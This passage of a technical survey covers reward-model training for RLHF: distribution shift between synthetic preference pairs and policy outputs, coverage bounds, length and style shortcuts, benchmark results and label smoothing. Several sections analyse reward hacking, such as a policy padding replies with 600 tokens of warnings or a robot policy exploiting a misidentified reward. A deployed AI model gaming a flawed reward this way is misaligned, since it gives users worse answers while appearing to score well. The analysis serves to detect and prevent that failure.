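$$\beta = \underbrace{\frac{q(y_1, y_2 \mid x)}{\Pr(y_1 \mid x)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}}_{\text{shift}} \times \underbrace{\frac{q(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}}_{\text{label error}}$$

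Here $q(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ is how often the recipe attaches label $l$ to this pair when it produces the pair. For RLAIF, the shift factor is 1. For RLCD and RMBoost, both factors can differ from 1, but the cancellation hides the label errors.

The formula omits label errors from failed edits, so Shen and colleagues count wrong labels against RLAIF but not against their own method, RMBoost. When a model told to make a reply worse improves it by changing "hot water" to "cold water", RMBoost records the better reply as the loser. If the recipe attaches that label to this pair 90% of the time, and 2% of people would agree with it, the label factor is 45. Omitting these errors may also favour RMBoost over RLCD, whose pairs the optional judge rejected much less often. The judge removes some failed edits, but the formula doesn't model this filtering either.

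A recipe can still gain from accepting some shift if its edits succeed much more often than a judge picks the right winner. The evidence for this comes from measured label accuracy and reward models' test results, since the simplified $\beta$ ignores failed edits. Ranking recipes by the shift factor alone is not justified.

For RLCD, the regrouped formula also gives the reward model that unlimited data would produce. With random ordering, the log-odds that RLCD labels $y_1$ as preferred are the score $R$ from DLMA, which is a difference between one number for $y_1$ and one for $y_2$. The Bradley-Terry model has exactly this form, so a sufficiently flexible reward model converges, up to a constant for each prompt, to

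$$r(x, y) = \log\frac{\Pr(y \mid x, I_+)}{\Pr(y \mid x, I_-)}$$

The reward model learns to recognise which prompt produced a response. Like $R$, its score is guaranteed to rank responses correctly only if the prompts affect nothing but the quality of the responses. If the score includes a bonus for length, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't remove that bonus.

### Correct labels on unrepresentative responses

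Shift without label errors is a standard problem in statistics called covariate shift. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs for each input stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the label.

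Covariate shift leaves the ideal solution unchanged if the labels follow people's true preferences, the model class contains the true reward, and the training data has sufficient support, meaning that it includes the kinds of pair needed to determine the scores. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that replacing the true probabilities with any others raises the expected loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is never negative. The true reward therefore minimizes the expected loss on each pair, so it remains best however often each pair appears. The shift factor could be 148 on some pairs and 1/148 on others without changing the ideal solution.

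If the model class doesn't contain the true reward (the model is misspecified), the frequencies do matter. Suppose the true reward for a reply of length $h$, in hundreds of tokens, is $-(h-2)^2$, which peaks at 200 tokens, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The least-squares line has a slope of $+2$ if the training replies are spread evenly around 100 tokens, and $-2$ if they are spread evenly around 300. So a reward model trained on short replies, even with perfectly correct labels, will give higher rewards to longer replies from a policy whose replies are already too long.

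*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, for large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal when the model is correctly specified. Developers fit Bradley-Terry reward models this way. When the model is misspecified, the optimal method for large samples weights each example by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and these ratios.

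A large neural network may still be misspecified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that very large models are approximately well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity brings a model closer to that case, but they also prove that kernel ridge regression, a flexible method, still converges to the best approximation for the training inputs when the true function lies outside its class.

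A larger network also can't fix errors in the Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose half of users prefer answer A to B and B to C, each by 2 points, and the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From this, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the best-fitting scores depend on which comparison appears most often in the training data.

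Even a correctly specified model has only a limited number of pairs to learn from. Ge and colleagues show that, with enough data and some regularity conditions, the extra loss on the target inputs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the trace of a matrix. $\mathcal{I}_S$, the Fisher information on the training data, measures how precisely that data determines each parameter. $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how strongly predictions on the target data depend on each parameter. The loss is large if the policy's responses depend on parameters that the training pairs barely constrain. No other method that uses only the training data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

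The logistic-regression example is close to a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. With $d$ features and a shift of size $r$, the trace is roughly $d + r^2$. For 100 features, a shift of 10 doubles the trace. A shift of 30 makes it ten times larger, so the developer would need about ten times as many pairs for the same guarantee. The shift is in a direction that has no effect on the true labels. For example, if bold text were irrelevant to quality and its use hardly varied in the training pairs, a reward model might give it a small weight by chance. That weight would cause a large scoring error when a policy used a lot of bold text.

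Systematic label errors, by contrast, change the probability of a label for a given pair, so the definition of covariate shift no longer applies. The best-fitting reward model then reproduces the judge's preferences instead of people's. In the earlier example, where the judge favoured the longer reply 58% of the time, training on a million more on-policy pairs would only reinforce the wrong ranking. More pairs can reduce the errors that come from limited data, and a larger model can reduce some misspecification, but correcting systematic label errors requires different labels.

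### How far on-policy error can exceed training error

Suppose that no pair is more than $C$ times as frequent among on-policy pairs as in the training distribution. Writing $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ for the two frequencies of a pair $z$, and $e(z)$ for the reward model's error on it,

$$\sum_z p(z)\,e(z) \;\le\; C \sum_z q(z)\,e(z)$$

On-policy error is therefore at most $C$ times the error on the training distribution. Both errors are measured against true preferences on new pairs. If they were measured against the recorded labels, a reward model that had learned a judge's bias would appear to make no mistakes.

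One reward model might have 2% error on heavily shifted pairs, with $C = 10$, and another 12% error on on-policy pairs, with $C = 1$. Under the bound, the first model's on-policy error could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The second model's on-policy error is 12%, because $C = 1$ means that the two distributions are identical. The first model has the worse guarantee but could still be the better model. Its guarantee would match the second model's at $C = 6$.

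The worst case is quite plausible for strongly contrasted pairs. Suppose a tenth of the training distribution resembles on-policy pairs and the rest consists of pairs with an obvious winner. If the reward model misranks 20% of the pairs that resemble on-policy ones and none of the others, its overall error is 2%, but its on-policy error is 20%.

For whole responses, $C$ is usually far too large to be useful. For example, West-of-N with 64 samples almost never selects a response of median rank, so $C$ is above $10^{17}$, yet the method improved best-of-64 choices in experiments by Pace and colleagues. The bound gives more sensible figures when $C$ is calculated for broad kinds of response. If numbered lists make up 10% of the policy's output and 1% of the training data, $C$ for lists is 10. The bound then works only if the reward model's error rate is about the same on the training lists as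 on the policy's lists.

### Reward shift in a 2026 theory of RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a less demanding measure of coverage. They bound the difference between a policy's performance as estimated from sampled responses and its true performance. The bound has one term for the limited number of prompts and responses, one for clipping the Kullback-Leibler penalty, and one for reward shift:

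$$\big|J^{\phi}(\theta) - J^{\star}(\theta)\big| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{L^{(2)}_{\text{train}}(\phi)}$$

$J^{\phi}(\theta)$ is the training objective for policy $\theta$ with the learned reward, and $J^{\star}(\theta)$ is the same objective with the true reward. $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy, and $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution in the reward model's training data. $L^{(2)}_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared error of the reward model's scores on $D_{\text{train}}$. $1 + \chi^2$ is the squared ratio of $D_\theta$ to $D_{\text{train}}$, averaged over the training data. It is at most $C$ and can be much smaller if extreme ratios are rare. In the example where a tenth of the training data resembles on-policy pairs, the first square root is about 3.2.

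The two square roots multiply, so score error and shift can be measured on one scale. A root-mean-square score error of 0.04 on shifted data, with a coverage factor of 3.2, gives the same limit as an error of about 0.13 on on-policy data. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't reduce this term, because it compares the two objectives under unlimited sampling.

The proof requires that the training data could contain any response the policy produces, and that $\chi^2$ is finite. Tang and colleagues also assume that the squared score error is bounded, which follows from their assumption that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound can still be too loose to use. If each of 100 independent tokens multiplies $1 + \chi^2$ by 1.05, the coverage factor is about 11.5. A typical score error of 0.1 then gives a limit of 1.15, although the true difference cannot exceed 1.

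The bound has no separate term for label noise, which affects it only through $L^{(2)}_{\text{train}}$. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't observe this quantity directly from pairwise labels. Squared score error is also an awkward measure for a Bradley-Terry model, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. A reward model that added 0.3 to every true score would rank all responses perfectly and still have a squared error of 0.09.

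Tang and colleagues also show that the coverage factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. Using contrasting prompts or rewrites to produce the responses affects only the response factor, so a developer can still bring the prompt factor down to 1 by drawing the training prompts from the same distribution as users' questions.

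## How shifted pairs affect judgement of the policy's responses, and how to test it

A reward model can learn from correctly labelled shifted pairs and still rank the policy's responses badly. The coverage bound permits this but doesn't explain how the errors arise. They arise in four main ways, which need different tests.

### Where the errors come from

If most training pairs have a large quality gap, the reward model learns only coarse distinctions, such as rejecting advice to throw away a wine-stained wool jumper. The policy's replies are all attempts to help, but one ends with "dry it flat" and another with "hang it up to dry", which stretches wet wool. Further training on pairs with a large gap does little to teach that difference, because the loss on them is already close to zero.

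Contrasting prompts also produce replies that differ in surface features, such as length, tone or refusals, and these features predict the label. A prompt asking for a harmless reply produces more apologies and refusals than one asking for a harmful reply, so the reward model can learn to reward apologies. If a user then asks whether bleach is safe for wool, the reward model may prefer a response from the policy that apologises for being unable to help over one that gives a correct warning.

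Some of the policy's common errors may never appear in the reward model's training data. Suppose the policy often recommends stain removers that don't exist. If neither prompt produces invented products, no training pair penalises them. The invented name may even raise the score, because specific advice usually came from the positive prompt. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem when they built the factual accuracy test in *RewardBench 2*. They collected wrong answers in two ways, by sampling models normally and by instructing them to make subtle factual errors. The errors from normal sampling were harder for reward models to detect.

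Finally, optimisation moves the policy towards responses that no pair covered. For example, a reward model trained on short replies may keep rewarding extra length, so the policy can score higher by repeating warnings about hot water for 600 tokens. Unlike the other errors, this one may not appear in the starting policy's responses.

### A length cue in numbers

Suppose the longer response in each pair is preferred in 95% of constructed pairs but only 55% of on-policy pairs. A reward model that has learned only to prefer longer responses would then be 95% accurate on held-out pairs from its training data but 55% accurate on on-policy pairs.

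Real reward models also learn something about content, but that may not help. Suppose the reward model can also detect which response has the sounder content, and that this signal is right 75% of the time on both kinds of pair, whichever response is longer. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model on the constructed pairs gives each signal a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \ \text{ for length}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \ \text{ for content}$$

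Length outweighs content whenever the two signals disagree, so the reward model ranks every pair of unequal length as it would using length alone. With on-policy training pairs, it would give length a weight of only $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, and would rank every pair by content.

| Test pairs | Trained on constructed pairs, accuracy % | Trained on on-policy pairs, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|
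| Constructed | 95 | 75 |
| On-policy, one long and one short | 55 | 75 |
| On-policy, equal length | 75 | 75 |
| On-policy, better response is shorter | 0 | 75 |

A developer who compared the two on constructed pairs would choose the wrong one, because it scores 20 points higher on them. The equal-length test shows that the reward model has learned something useful about content, but the last row shows that length always overrides content when they conflict. Real length differences vary, so real accuracies would be above 0%, but the same pattern can appear.

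### High test accuracy and a bad policy

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed the effect of optimisation in simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

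| Task | Reward model's test accuracy, % | Success with learned reward, % | Success with true reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, almost every training movement brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front. The learned reward therefore favoured a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance, which was the correct target. The two distances are the same while the spoon is in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed distance is negative, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. The learned reward gave the badly trained policy an average of 277 and the good one 124, which rules out a failure of the reinforcement learning.

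Only the behaviour changed, while the task and the preferences stayed the same, so the closest equivalent in language models is response shift during reinforcement learning. The experiments used small control problems rather than text, so the success rates are weak evidence of how much a language model's performance would drop. They do show that complete failure can occur despite high test accuracy, even when pairs are abundant and correctly ordered.

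Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching policy. A developer can't remove length or tone from a written response, but can collect pairs in which these features vary independently of quality. Tien and colleagues also recommend covering a broader range of data and asking for new preferences as training proceeds.

### Accuracy on other preference datasets

Prompts, responses and preferences can each shift. Prompts shift when a reward model trained on cooking questions judges legal ones, and preferences shift when a new group of annotators wants shorter answers. Only response shift is directly relevant to the trade-off between label accuracy and resemblance to the policy's responses, because a developer can use the same prompts and the same standard of quality with any method of making pairs. Most studies that train a reward model on one dataset and test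 it on another change all three at once.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets, and tested them on that dataset and five others. Accuracy was 3 to 14 points lower on the other datasets. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.5% on UltraFeedback and averaged 65.6% on the others. The datasets differed in prompts, in the models that wrote the responses, and in whether people or GPT-4 supplied the labels.

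Measuring the effect of shift also requires a comparison with a reward model trained on data like the test set, because some datasets are harder than others. The same Gemma model was right on 58.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, almost 20 points below its accuracy on UltraFeedback. But a model trained on the Anthropic data reached only 70.4% there, so shift accounts for about 12 points of the drop, and the rest reflects harder pairs or noisier labels. On Chatbot Arena data, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, slightly above the 74.1% of a model trained on Arena, probably because UltraFeedback is much larger.

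*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare the harm from noisy labels with the harm from shift. In its experiments, a small teacher model learns from the original labels on half of a dataset and then labels the other half, which is used to train a larger student. The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with 8-billion-parameter students from the Llama and Qwen families. Each student was trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its category.

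The main finding is that such students can look successful on familiar data but transfer poorly. Ordinary training gave better results, with the student beating its teacher on 22 of 24 unfamiliar test sets, though sometimes by less than a point. A more informative comparison is with models trained on the original labels, which serve as a ceiling. On average, ordinary students scored 1.0 points below this ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points below it on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 points of the second gap to the teacher's labels. The remaining 5.2 points persisted with the original labels, so in this setting shift did much more harm than the teacher's mistakes. Le and colleagues note that prompts, response styles, annotation methods and preferences all changed together, so response shift alone may have done much less harm.

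Their remedy, called ANCHOR, limits how far training changes the student's internal representations. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{anchor}}$$

where $D_{\text{anchor}}$ is the average squared difference between the student's hidden states on the response tokens and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The idea is that the pretrained model already represents many features relevant to quality, and that training on one narrow dataset can overwrite them. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the student's advantage over its teacher from 1.7 to 3.6 points on familiar data and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It took about 14% more training time.

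ANCHOR does not always help. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on the Anthropic data. The penalty can preserve general features, but it can't add information about errors that were absent from the training pairs.

### Changing only the responses

Lin and colleagues also tested response shift separately. They kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts, generated new responses with Llama 3 8B before and after further preference training, and had GPT-4 label them using the dataset's original procedure. This setup resembles using a reward model trained on other models' text to judge one policy, but they used it mainly to compare explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer for the score. An implicit one computes the score from how much more likely a response is under a language model trained with DPO than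 under the starting model. Explicit models were more accurate under response shift.

Even here, accuracy could fall either because the reward model is less accurate on Llama's style or because the new pairs are closer in quality. UltraFeedback's responses come from several models of different ability, while two responses from a single Llama model are probably more alike in quality and so harder to rank. Separating the two causes would require pairs with similar quality gaps from both sources.

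Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested a more controlled shift by paraphrasing or translating UltraFeedback's test responses. The prompts and labels stayed the same, and the meaning should have too. Across six language models, explicit reward models usually beat implicit ones on these altered responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one response affects the scores of similar ones. An explicit reward model that learns to score "rinse it in cold water" highly tends to raise the score of "use cool water to rinse it" too, because the two have similar hidden representations. An implicit model depends more on the exact tokens, so the paraphrase's score may stay the same or even fall. This is a reason for developers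 who expect response shift to train an explicit reward model, although misleading cues can still affect its scores.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses both to detect shortcuts and to weaken them. Before training, simple rules create versions of each preferred response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone, while keeping the main content. During training, the reward model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected response. If $m$ is the original score difference and $m_k$ is the difference after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity is

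$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| + \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. The pair's loss then receives a weight of $1 - s$, with a minimum of 0.1. If removing bold text and stock phrases changes the score difference by 0.6 on average but never reverses the ranking, the weight is 0.4.

Qwen3 models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split, and the incorrect answer does in the hard split.

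| Reward model | Training | Easy, % | Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 |
| | DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 |
| | DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 |

The ordinary 4B model's accuracy drops 50 points when style favors the worse response, much as the length example would lead us to expect. DynaCF raises accuracy on these pairs to 50%, which is no better than guessing, so most of the dependence on style remains. On RewardBench 2, DynaCF raises the overall score by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

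The weights have to be updated as the model trains. Computing the sensitivity scores only once, before training, lowered the 4B model's hard-split accuracy to 38.5%, because the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the scores were meant to find. The edits shift only the responses, but the benchmarks also use different prompts from the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may accidentally remove useful content and that they edit only the preferred responses. A reward model that has learned to penalise something in rejected responses, such as curtness, could therefore pass their check.

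### Benchmarks, best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Public benchmarks consist of other people's pairs, with responses from models that may differ greatly from the policy. Their scores can still indicate how well a reward model selects responses. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. They then had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model, on seven other tests covering areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

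The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model using PPO with each of 17 reward models, and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. The next table omits three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
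|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B (9 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting from the Tulu policy's responses, yet they produced the weakest policies. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved the policy by less than half a point, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 improved it by 6 points. Changing the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty did not remove the gap.

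Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They call such a reward model "on-policy", referring to the weights its training started from, not the responses in its training pairs. Matching the responses was not enough, since a Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tulu preference data, which already included responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, still reached only 56.4 with PPO.

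The recommendation relies on three reward models with the same base, so the cause could be something particular to Llama Instruct. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would help test this. The cause of the lower PPO scores with Skywork data is also unclear. Malik and colleagues attribute them to unfamiliar prompts, but leaving out the Tulu data also removed the Tulu policy's own responses.

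A reward model's base model also matters for testing. Reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses somewhat higher than the other reward models did. This preference can change the ranking on a benchmark that mixes responses from many models, but it mostly cancels when both responses in a pair come from the same policy.

Other work also finds a weak link between benchmark accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model to simulate true quality. Even when they measured accuracy on the training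 prompts, its rank correlation with the gain in simulated true quality was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3, so small differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation is that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although reinforcement learning does not respond to them equally. It generally makes a response more likely when its score is above the policy's current average for that prompt, and less likely when it is below. Suppose the average is 0.2, and the reward model gives a good response −0.5 and a worse one −0.3. The ranking is wrong, but the worse response still becomes less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct when

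$$r(x, y_-) < \max\{r(x, y_+),\, \bar{V}(x)\}$$

where $\bar{V}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. This measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy, although the correlation stayed below 0.4. It also forgives a reward model for undervaluing the good response, which matters if that response is much better than anything the policy usually writes.

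Giving a mediocre response a fairly high score can do more harm than the reward model's accuracy suggests. In a simplified experiment, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy settled on it and took far longer to find the best one. Falsely scoring the mediocre response at −1 removed the delay. A coarse reward model that gives any fluent, passable answer a high score could cause a similar delay.

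*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. This supports testing a reward model on the preferences it will be used to judge, but a benchmark's fixed responses still can't represent those of every policy.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

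The most direct test samples new pairs of responses from the policy, using the same settings as in deployment or reinforcement learning, on prompts that resemble real use and did not appear in training. Nearly identical pairs should stay in the test set because the policy produces them. Asking a model to insert errors would take less effort, but the factuality experiment in RewardBench 2 suggests that it would make the test too easy.

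These pairs should be labelled by people or by a judge that did not label the training data. If the training judge always picked the longer response and also labelled the test pairs, the reward model in the length example would have an accuracy of 100% on pairs of unequal length. Random labelling mistakes make accuracies above 50% look lower and the differences between them look smaller. If one test label in ten is wrong at random, true accuracies of 75% and 55% appear as 70% and 54%.

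Average accuracy can hide the fact that a reward model makes only coarse distinctions, so accuracy should be reported separately for pairs with small, medium and large quality gaps. The gaps have to be measured with the human or independent ratings, because sorting pairs by the reward model's own score differences would put its confident mistakes among the pairs with large gaps. With 400 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about 2.5 points. If those pairs are split into four groups of 100, the standard error for each group is about 5 points. A few hundred pairs can therefore reveal a serious failure but can't distinguish between two good reward models.

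To test for a length cue, the developer can compare the reward model's accuracy on three groups of on-policy pairs, where the winner is longer than the loser, shorter, or about the same length. High accuracy when the winner is longer and low accuracy when it is shorter is a clear warning that the model is relying on length, even if the overall average looks acceptable. The same approach works for bullet points, apologies or a confident tone. When natural pairs that isolate a feature are rare, edits like those in DynaCF can change one feature at a time. Someone should check a sample of the edits, since one that shortens a response by cutting "dry it flat" also removes useful advice.

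Best-of-N tests whether the reward model can find good responses in a larger sample. As in the West-of-N experiments, an independent rater compares the response the model scores highest with a single random response. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, a pairwise accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a correlation of $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$ between them. With 16 samples, the chosen response is then on average $1.77\rho$ standard deviations better than a random one. This gain is 0.28 standard deviations at 55% accuracy and 1.25 at 75%, so the test easily distinguishes the two.

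Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 samples shows whether the gain keeps growing. If it shrinks at higher N, the reward model is probably overrating some unusual responses, which a test on random pairs would rarely include. Two raters are safer than one, in case one shares the reward model's biases. When the accuracy and selection tests give conflicting results, as they did in West-of-N's second round, the selection test should count for more if the reward model is meant for best-of-N sampling.

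The Llama-based reward models show that a reward model can select good responses from the starting policy and still be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. The developer should therefore also train the policy briefly, sample new pairs from the updated policy and repeat the accuracy tests on them. Meanwhile, an independent rater can compare responses from successive checkpoints to detect overoptimization.

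## Training with shifted pairs: mixing, filtering, weighting and refreshing

If on-policy tests show that a reward model trained on shifted pairs ranks the policy's responses badly, the developer can still use those pairs. They can add better pairs, change the order of training or change how much each pair counts, all of which are cheaper than collecting new labels for everything. But a remedy for label noise can increase distribution shift, and vice versa.

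### Mixing in human-labelled pairs

Most developers already have some human labels, so the obvious approach is to train on human and synthetic pairs together. Shen and colleagues did this with four reward models, adding enough synthetic pairs to make up 30% to 50% of the data. The table gives accuracy on each dataset's own test pairs.

| Reward model | Dataset | Original pairs only, % | + RLAIF | + West-of-N | + RLCD | + RMBoost |
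|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | QA Feedback | 63.67 | 61.33 | 60.94 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| | Ultra Feedback | 79.69 | 76.17 | 88.28 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| | TLDR | 74.61 | 73.83 | 75.00 | 76.56 | 77.34 |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | QA Feedback | 67.58 | 65.23 | 65.63 | 66.80 | 68.36 |
| | Ultra Feedback | 92.97 | 89.06 | 90.63 | 93.75 | 94.14 |
| | TLDR | 80.47 | 79.69 | 80.08 | 81.26 | 82.81 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | QA Feedback | 70.31 | 64.06 | 67.17 | 70.31 | 75.00 |
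| | Ultra Feedback | 90.63 | 89.56 | 92.97 | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| | TLDR | 71.48 | 70.31 | 71.09 | 72.27 | 72.66 |
| Gemma 2B | Ultra Feedback | 86.28 | 82.81 | 85.94 | 87.50 | 87.88 |
| | TLDR | 70.69 | 67.67 | 70.70 | 71.48 | 71.53 |

Adding RLAIF pairs lowered accuracy in all 11 cases, by 2.6 points on average. West-of-N pairs lowered it in seven cases, and RLCD pairs lowered it in one and made no difference in another. RMBoost pairs raised it in every case, by 3.0 points on average. That average falls to 2.3 points if we exclude Gemini-Nano-1's result on Ultra Feedback, where the score without synthetic pairs was unusually low.

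Each accuracy may have a standard error of about 3 points, so a single cell is weak evidence. The consistent direction of the results is harder to attribute to chance, but the 11 results aren't independent because the four reward models share test pairs. The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, although Shen and colleagues describe all the original pairs as human-rated.

PaLM 2-L generated the synthetic data for every method, so an unfamiliar writing style is unlikely to explain why RLAIF pairs did harm and RMBoost pairs didn't. Wrong labels on close pairs are a more likely cause. When two sources label the same kind of pair differently, the reward model fits a weighted average of them. Take the earlier example in which people prefer the shorter reply 60% of the time and the judge's labels favour it only 42% of the time. If a share $s$ of the pairs has the judge's labels, the mixture favours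 the shorter reply with probability

$$0.60\,(1-s) + 0.42\,s = 0.60 - 0.18\,s$$

This stays above one half until $s$ reaches 0.56. With seven synthetic pairs for every human one, it falls to 0.44, and the reward model learns the judge's ranking. Shen and colleagues found in a pilot on QA Feedback that a 7:1 mixture could lower accuracy, though they don't say by how much.

A weaker generator can cancel the gain. With RMBoost pairs written by GPT-3.5, Gemini-Nano-1 scored 63.28% on QA Feedback, slightly below the 63.67% it scored with human pairs alone. With Mistral-7B as the reward model, the gains from RMBoost were under half a point on both datasets tested.

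None of these test pairs came from the policy. In a test closer to actual use, Shen and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of nine responses from a fine-tuned model, then compared the choices using a larger reward model. By this measure, reward models trained on RMBoost data generally chose better responses than those trained with the other synthetic methods. But the larger reward model was trained on the original pairs from the same datasets, so it could share their biases.

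### Machine labels first, human labels last

A developer can train on the plentiful machine labels first and then on the scarce human ones, instead of mixing them. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for generated music in *CMI-RewardBench*. Their reward model gives each clip one score for musicality and another for how well it follows the instruction, and it learns from pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a text reward model. Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, labelled about 110,000 pairs, and human annotators labelled 4,027, of which 500 formed the test set.

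| Training | Musicality, % | Following instructions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Human labels only | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| Machine labels, then human labels | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Machine labels with label smoothing, then human labels | 77.8 | 74.0 |

Without label smoothing, the machine labels added almost nothing to musicality and less than 2 points to the other score. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. On human-labelled pairs, the loss of the model trained on machine labels could exceed 1.2, while a model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.69. A reward model that is right on 71% of pairs has a loss of 1.2 if it assigns about 98% probability to its choice in every pair, but 0.60 if it assigns 71%.

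Label smoothing replaces the certain target of 1 with a slightly lower one:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon/2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label favours the first clip and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets become 0.9 and 0.1, so the best-fitting score difference on a pair with a clear winner is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, and training doesn't push it higher. The formula has the same form as the one for random label flips, so in expectation smoothing has the same effect as flipping one label in ten at random. This limits how confident the model gets but doesn't correct any labels. If the judge favours the longer reply 58% of the time, smoothing changes the target to 56%, which still wrongly favours the longer reply. Smoothing also narrows the gap between a slight preference and an overwhelming one.

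The two runs differed in length as well as smoothing. The smoothed run stopped after one and a half passes over the machine labels, while the other ran to convergence. But Ma and colleagues report that smoothed runs of anywhere from 2,000 to 20,000 steps reached about 75.3%, apparently averaged over the two scores and measured after training on human labels. The unsmoothed run averaged 73.1%, so smoothing probably accounts for much of the gain. With 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

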